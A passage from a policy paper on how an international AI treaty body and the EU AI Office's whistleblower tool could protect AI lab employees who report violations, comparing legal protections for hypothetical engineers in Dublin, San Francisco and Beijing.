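In August 2014 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against him. The court presumed that the ban did not apply outside the United States because Congress had not indicated that it did. The employee, the employer and the alleged retaliation were all abroad, and the employer's listing on an American stock exchange was not enough to bring the case under the ban.

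About five weeks later the same regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), announced an award of more than $30 million to a whistleblower who lived abroad, its largest until then. The SEC explained in its decision that the Siemens ruling did not prevent it from paying, because rewards and protection served different purposes. A person in Liu's position could therefore receive a large award from the SEC for a tip and have no claim in an American court for being fired over it.

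The two outcomes are consistent because paying a reward requires only the recipient's bank account, while enforcing a ban on retaliation requires power over an employer in another country. The same is true for a treaty body, which suggests that money is one of the few forms of protection it could provide to reporters in any country.

The treaty body could not fund payments to reporters as the SEC does, because it would collect no fines. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that their reports lead to. According to Bullock and Arnold, it had paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people by mid-2025, an average of about $5 million each. The treaty body could instead run a hardship fund for reporters who lose their income. If it promised five years' pay to engineers earning $400,000, each case would cost $2 million. Ten cases would cost $20 million, a small sum for governments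 that host data centres worth billions.

A replacement income is also safer for the treaty body's reputation than a prize. An accused state will say that a rival bribed the witness, and under espionage laws a payment from abroad would look like evidence of this. The fund should pay only people who have suffered a loss, keep the payments secret, and wait to pay until the reporter is somewhere her own government cannot prosecute her for accepting the money.

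The treaty can also close the gap that defeated Liu's claim. It should oblige each party to ban retaliation by companies based in its territory, wherever the employee works, and to let foreign employees sue in the courts of the company's home country. American legislators can make a statute apply abroad if they say so clearly. An engineer in Taiwan could then claim compensation from an American lab in California, even if her country was not a party to the treaty.

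### What the draft agreement offers

The protections in *Article X* are broader than the Directive's. Parties would have to prohibit and prevent retaliation, and the listed examples include criminal actions, imprisonment, visa cancellation, restrictions on movement and physical violence as well as dismissal and blacklisting. This covers retaliation by state officials, such as police at an airport, which the Directive's definition does not. Any contract term that limits protected disclosures would be void. Parties would also have to offer reporters and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, provide safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their transit.

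The draft has no reversed burden of proof, interim relief, legal aid or compensation, the kinds of provision that the European assessments found weakest in national laws. A treaty that copied only the ban on retaliation would repeat the mistake of countries whose laws appear to offer strong protection but make it hard for whistleblowers to win a case. The draft should copy the Directive's Article 21 almost word for word, and add the stricter proposal from the Government Accountability Project and its partner that an employer must show its action was "not linked in any way" to the report.

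The draft also omits colleagues. If six engineers knew about a prohibited run and one of them fled, the five who stayed would be in danger. The draft protects "close associates", but that term might not cover colleagues who barely know the engineer who fled. The treaty should name colleagues expressly, as the Directive does.

The draft relies mainly on asylum to protect reporters from states that want to punish them, and asylum has worked at least once for someone in a comparable position. Christoph Meili, one of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who received death threats, was a night guard at a Swiss bank. In January 1997 he rescued wartime records from the shredding room and gave them to a Jewish organisation in Zurich. Swiss prosecutors investigated whether he had broken bank secrecy. He went to the United States, where Congress passed a private law giving him and his family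 permanent residence.

An act of Congress for one family doesn't protect other whistleblowers, and the ordinary routes are narrow. The refugee convention protects people who fear persecution for reasons such as political opinion, but a government would argue that it was only prosecuting someone for stealing secrets. Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the United States gives to foreign witnesses and informants. The law allows only 250 of these a year, and a law enforcement agency has to request each one. The draft's direct obligation to offer protection would be clearer than either route.

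Leaving the country is the harder part. A reporter in Beijing or San Francisco has to cross a border that her home state controls, and if that state is the violator, its officers may not honour the treaty body's travel document. In China, people with access to state secrets need official permission to go abroad. An embassy could shelter the reporter but might be unable to get her out of the country. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, spent almost seven years in Ecuador's embassy in London because Britain would not let him leave for Ecuador.

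Asylum therefore works best for people who are already abroad, and handlers should tell reporters so. An engineer who is going to a conference in Singapore next month may be wise to wait and report from there. If her family is at home, she may prefer to wait until they can travel with her. The delay would do harm if her report concerned a 90-day training run, but if she reported from home and was imprisoned, she could not answer follow-up questions.

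The choice of host country also matters. An American engineer who fled to China with knowledge of her lab's methods would look like a defector, whatever she had reported, as would a Chinese engineer who fled to the United States. The treaty body should arrange in advance for smaller states to receive whistleblowers, on condition that those states' intelligence services leave the whistleblowers alone. The International Criminal Court, which has agreements with a number of states that accept endangered witnesses, is a useful precedent because, like a treaty body, it has no police force and sometimes needs witnesses who live under the government they accuse.

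### When a party breaks its word

Suppose an engineer's home state has signed the treaty and passed every law it requires. She reports a secret government training run, inspectors come, and a week later the police arrest her for tax fraud.

Under *Article X*, mistreating a whistleblower is a violation of the treaty. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, a commentary on the draft's next article, describes how such a violation would be handled. A state would have five days to answer a request for clarification, half the time allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Executive Council could try to settle the dispute, encourage the parties to take it to the International Court of Justice, and recommend remedies, including sanctions. It could also bring the matter to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council.

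This might be enough for a medium-sized country, because sanctions would hurt it more than it would gain by detaining one engineer. The United States and China, however, could stop the process at several points. Both have a veto in the Security Council, and neither accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In the paper version of the draft, where the council decides by consensus, either could also block a finding that it had done anything wrong. Even an impartial council might hesitate to risk the whole agreement over one arrest.

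In December 2014 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court dropped the charges against Uhuru Kenyatta, then Kenya's president, after important witnesses had withdrawn or changed their accounts and the Kenyan government had failed to hand over records. As a member of the court, Kenya had a legal duty to cooperate.

The request for clarification can itself expose the reporter. If the treaty body asks a government why it has arrested a particular engineer, it confirms that she was the source. Before an arrest, the body should make such a request only with her consent. It could also have labs routinely report all departures, transfers and suspensions of relevant staff. Handlers could then notice that something had happened to a reporter without mentioning her name, and disguise their interest in her by asking about every change in a quarter. The lab would probably object on privacy grounds,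 and the reports would not help anonymous reporters.

Once the engineer has been arrested, she has less reason to hide that she made a report, and the treaty could apply the reversed burden of proof to the state. With her consent, or that of a person she had chosen in advance, the treaty body's panel of judges would certify that she had made a report. For perhaps five years after that report, any arrest, travel ban or loss of work would count as retaliation unless the government convinced the judges otherwise. The government would have to show the judges the tax file and allow an independent observer at the trial. If it refused, the presumption of retaliation would stand.

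No judge could make the government release her, and a violating state might accept the embarrassment. The rule would still discourage retaliation, because punishing a reporter after inspectors have found nothing gives rival governments a reason to think the inspection missed something. The treaty could allow a second inspection of the site whenever the judges find retaliation, outside the annual limit of 20 and without another council vote. A government that was hiding chips would then have a selfish reason to leave the engineer alone, at least until it had moved them.

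## The EU AI Office's reporting tool: the nearest existing case

No treaty body takes reports from AI lab employees, but the EU's AI Office has accepted them through an online whistleblower tool since 24 November 2025. The office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models and enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. The Act binds every company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. Many of the people who could report a breach, such as engineers in California, therefore live under another government's law, as a treaty body's reporters would.

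### How the tool works

The European Commission opens the tool to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Reporters may stay anonymous, write in any official EU language and attach documents. Each report gets a secure inbox, where the office posts updates and questions and the reporter can reply anonymously.

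The software is Integrity Line, a product of EQS, the vendor that interviewed the head of the ISO 37002 working group. The Latvian central bank's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* gives the tool's address, which is on EQS's domain. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, EQS hosts the platform in Microsoft's Azure data centres inside the EU and encrypts the data. Encryption should keep the host from reading reports, but a treaty body should still run its own servers, because Microsoft is an AI company and is subject to a government that reports might accuse.

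Three designated staff members receive all the reports, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a commentary by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies. They need the reporter's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. Three people are unlikely to read all 24 official EU languages, so the office probably needs translators or translation software for some reports. Each translator is another person who could leak information.

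The office has also set itself deadlines of seven working days to confirm receipt, 14 working days to tell the reporter whether it can handle the case, and three months to give feedback, or six in exceptional circumstances (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The 14-working-day deadline improves on the Directive, which sets no deadline for an authority to tell a reporter whether it can handle her case.

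The Directive's duties for external channels bind only national authorities, so it did not oblige the AI Office to do any of this. The AI Office copied the main rules into its own policy, which AIWI calls unprecedented for an EU-level body. AIWI helped draft the policies and is not a neutral judge, but it is right that the step is important. An international recipient adopted the European rules on handling reports without waiting for any government to legislate. However, an office can drop a voluntary policy, so a treaty body should put the same rules into binding regulations.

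### Complaints from everyone else

The AI Office runs two other channels, and neither accepts anonymous submissions.

| | Whistleblower tool | Complaint tool | Downstream provider channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People with a professional connection to the provider | Any person or organisation | Companies that build on another company's model |
| Subject | General-purpose models, and AI systems that the office supervises | Only those AI systems | Providers' duties concerning general-purpose models |
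| Name | Optional | Required | Required |
| Further contact | Anonymous inbox | Reference number | Reference number |

The European Commission tells people not to use the complaint tool for infringements of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out the duties of model providers, including the duty to keep the most capable models secure. A journalist or academic who suspects that a lab has neglected this duty therefore has no form for reporting it. If a treaty body copied this arrangement, someone renting the building next to a hidden data centre would also have no form for reporting their suspicions.

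Separating the channels keeps the number of reports down for a team of three, and a complainant who gives a name is easier to question. But an engineer who opened the complaint tool by mistake would have to identify herself. A treaty body could avoid both problems with a single anonymous form that includes an optional question about how the sender got the information.

### When protection began

Two provisions together protect people who use the tool. Article 87 of the AI Act, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 87*, applies the Whistleblowing Directive to reports of infringements of the Act, which would often otherwise fall outside the Directive's list of subjects. Article 6(4) of the Directive protects people who report to an EU office on the same terms as those who report to a national authority, which makes the AI Office a valid recipient.

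Protection under Article 87 began as planned on 2 August 2026, more than eight months after the tool opened. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left Article 87 unchanged. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, in which the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with some listed exceptions that do not include Article 87.

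People who used the tool before then had less protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's warning that the law did not protect them from retaliation for breaking non-disclosure agreements. The Commission also said that some reports might already qualify for protection under older EU laws on product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security, according to Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025).

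Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, argued that existing product safety rules might already cover AI concerns, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. AIWI reasons that the AI Act is itself a product safety law. That argument looks weak because, for product safety, Article 2 of the Directive protects only reports about the EU laws listed in its annex, so being a product safety law is not enough. Legislators would also hardly have needed Article 87 of the AI Act if the Directive had already covered the Act.

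It is also unclear whether the Directive protects someone who reported in March 2026 and lost her job in October. The lab could argue that her report fell outside the Directive's scope when she made it, and Article 6 requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information was within scope. She could reply that the dismissal happened after Article 87 applied. An early reporter's safest course was to send the report again after 2 August. If a treaty body opens its channel before the national laws are ready, the treaty should expressly protect reports made before then.

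### Dublin and San Francisco

Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose model and offers it in Europe. Two of its engineers, one in Dublin and one in San Francisco, notice that outsiders could easily steal the model. Koivula and Koch's overview of whistleblowing and the AI Act gives inadequate cybersecurity of this kind as an example of a breach that an employee could report under Article 55.

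Both can send the same report through the same form. If they submit it on Monday 1 February 2027, the AI Office should confirm receipt by 10 February and tell them by 19 February whether it can handle the case. They should have feedback by about the start of May, or by August if the case is exceptional. These dates do not depend on the employee's nationality or where she writes from.

If the company dismisses the Dublin engineer, she can sue in Ireland and rely on the Directive's reversed burden of proof and its immunity for breaking a duty of secrecy. Koivula and Koch nevertheless expected reporting to a national authority, which can pass the case on to Brussels, to give the strongest protection, because member states had not yet added the AI Act to their whistleblowing laws. As worded, Article 6(4) treats the two routes equally, so their advice mainly guards against a narrow national statute.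 That risk is lower in Ireland than in most member states because Irish law covers failures to comply with legal obligations in general.

When Koivula and Koch wrote, Ireland had not designated an authority to take reports about AI. The engineer could still write to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who takes whistleblower reports generally. The engineer would be sensible to contact the Commissioner as well as the AI Office, because competent authorities have a duty to help reporters against retaliation, and the AI Office is not a competent authority.

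The San Francisco engineer has no claim under the Directive, because it protects people only if EU law governs their working relationship. Koivula and Koch explain that this includes people based in the EU on a foreign contract and people based abroad on an EU contract. An American working in Dublin therefore has the same rights as an Irish colleague, while an Irish engineer who moves to California on a new American contract loses them.

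His own state's law may help him a little. SB 53 does not list the AI Office among its recipients, but *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for lab staff, points to a broader Californian rule that protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of a state or federal statute. Weak security that contradicts the company's published safety framework would be such a breach. The rule does not mention foreign agencies, so he would be wise to send the same facts to California's attorney general. AIWI adds that he might gain protection through the American securities regulator if the company has materially misled its shareholders, though this takes a separate procedure and a lawyer.

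Attaching documents is riskier for him than for his colleague in Dublin, because the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not cover reports to an office in Brussels. He should describe the security flaw in his own words instead.

He does have one protection from Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how providers can comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen quote the chapter's promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives competent authorities work-related information about systemic risks. The promise is not limited to people on European contracts. If "competent authorities" had the Directive's meaning, the phrase would exclude the AI Office, but that reading would be odd in a code written for companies the AI Office supervises.

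If the company broke the promise, it would have a harder time showing that it complied with the AI Act, and the AI Office could put pressure on it. The office could not give the engineer his job back or award him lost pay. Still, this is the only European protection that covers him in California, and the company accepts it because it wants to sell in Europe. Companies that have not signed, such as Meta, have not made the promise.

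### Beijing

Now suppose that a third engineer finds the same flaw at a Chinese lab in Beijing.

| | Dublin | San Francisco | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer can send | A report and documents | The same, though documents could bring a lawsuit | The same, but not in Chinese, and almost any internal fact could bring a prosecution |
| Answers due | 7 and 14 working days, then 3 to 6 months | The same | The same, if it is safe to log in |
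| Protection from the employer | Irish law on the Directive's model | Possibly Californian law, and the company's promise if it signed the code | None from the EU, unless the lab signed the code |
| Protection from the state | Considerable, except for classified information | None from the EU | None from the EU |

If a Chinese lab offers its model in Europe, the AI Act applies to it, and the AI Office should read an employee's report as carefully as any other. She would have to write in an EU language. Many engineers could do this with little difficulty, but one who uses a Chinese translation service would be showing her report to a company that must cooperate with the police. Each visit to the reporting tool's inbox adds to her risk, and China punishes people who supply intelligence to foreign organisations.

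Anonymity would therefore be the Beijing engineer's only protection. For the Dublin engineer it is an extra precaution, and she can give it up later if she needs to prove in court that she made the report. The Beijing engineer would gain nothing by identifying herself, unless she had left the country and needed the office to confirm her story.

If the Chinese lab offers nothing in Europe, the AI Office has no power over it. Nor does the Office have power over a government laboratory, in any country, that trains a model for military use, because the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A treaty body would most want to hear about this kind of laboratory.

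Even commercial labs can do much that the Act does not cover. Article 2(8), as given in the Emerging Technology Observatory's database, excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Koivula and Koch also find it unclear whether the law protects reports about risks that arise only from a company's internal use of its models. A secret training run of the kind a treaty would ban might therefore not breach European law until the company released the model.

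Article 87 protects people who report infringements of the Act, but at the launch the AI Office also welcomed information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as quoted by AIWI. An engineer in Dublin who responded by reporting an alarming but lawful experiment might discover in court that the law did not protect them. A treaty body should invite reports on lawful dangers only once the parties' laws protect the people who send them.

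### Reactions and results

Whistleblower groups mostly welcomed the tool. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* notes that AI workers in the United States can use it, though the office cannot protect them from retaliation. Blueprint, which had campaigned for such a channel, wants other countries to follow the EU and says that California's law falls short of the EU tool. AIWI cautions that it cannot verify the confidentiality promises and that the office has yet to prove it can enforce the rules.

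AIWI expects insiders abroad to use the tool because of its confidentiality, its staff's knowledge of AI and trust in enforcement. It cites as a precedent that 20% of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) whistleblower rewards in 2021 went to people outside the United States. This shows that people will report to a foreign agency that cannot protect them. It is weaker evidence that they will report to the AI Office, because the SEC can pay millions of dollars for a tip and the AI Office pays nothing.

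The number of reports would be better evidence, but the Commission's page on the tool does not give it. Results are also hard to judge. The Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026, and an investigation opened that day could easily still be running in December. Even a published fine might not show whether an insider had prompted it, because saying so could expose the reporter. The office could publish yearly totals without that risk if they were large enough. If only a few reports came in from a handful of companies, a breakdown by company would risk exposing reporters.

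The office has staff who can follow up on reports. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* cites a parliamentary answer in which Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds.

### Fines, courts and a market

The AI Office can make companies answer its questions. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information and corrective measures from their providers, and impose sanctions, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, the 2026 amendments also allow inspections and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion that refused an inspection for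 30 days could owe up to about €82 million.

Inspectors may enter only premises "located in the Union", so the AI Office could visit a company's Dublin branch but not its servers in Texas. It can still demand documents about those servers, and the company will probably supply them to keep its European customers. A treaty body could not put the same pressure on a government, because it has no market to close and a state laboratory may have no customers.

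The European procedure also assumes that the host government will not side with the company. Before an inspection, the AI Office must inform the market surveillance authority (the regulator that checks products on sale) of the member state where the company or its legal representative is based. If the company resists, the national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Both rules are sensible when an Irish regulator has no reason to warn an American company. Under a treaty, the duty to inform the host government would give a violating state advance notice, and its police might block the inspectors.

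Inspectors must also tell the provider the subject and purpose of the investigation. The provider can later see much of the office's file, except for confidential information, though the office may use whatever it needs to prove an infringement. The company learns enough to start guessing who talked, so the office's promise to ask for consent before sharing a reporter's identity is then very important.

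Another advantage of the European system is that reporters can sue for damages, which matters most to those outside the EU. If the AI Office leaked the San Francisco engineer's name, he could sue at the EU's courts in Luxembourg, as Stanley Adams did after the Commission exposed him. Adams was neither a citizen nor a resident of a member state when he gave the Commission the documents. If the new treaty body were immune from national courts, the engineer would have no court in which to sue it. The treaty should therefore set up a small tribunal to hear reporters' claims, with judges whom the body cannot dismiss and a fund from which they can order payment.

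States could also give a treaty body commercial leverage like the EU's. The parties could allow a lab to sell models or buy advanced chips in their territory only if it promised not to retaliate against anyone, anywhere, who reported to the body. The body's own judges would decide whether the lab had kept that promise. The San Francisco engineer would then have a remedy that did not depend on Californian law. The condition would work best against labs that need foreign customers or chips, and it would do little for an engineer who worked for the state.
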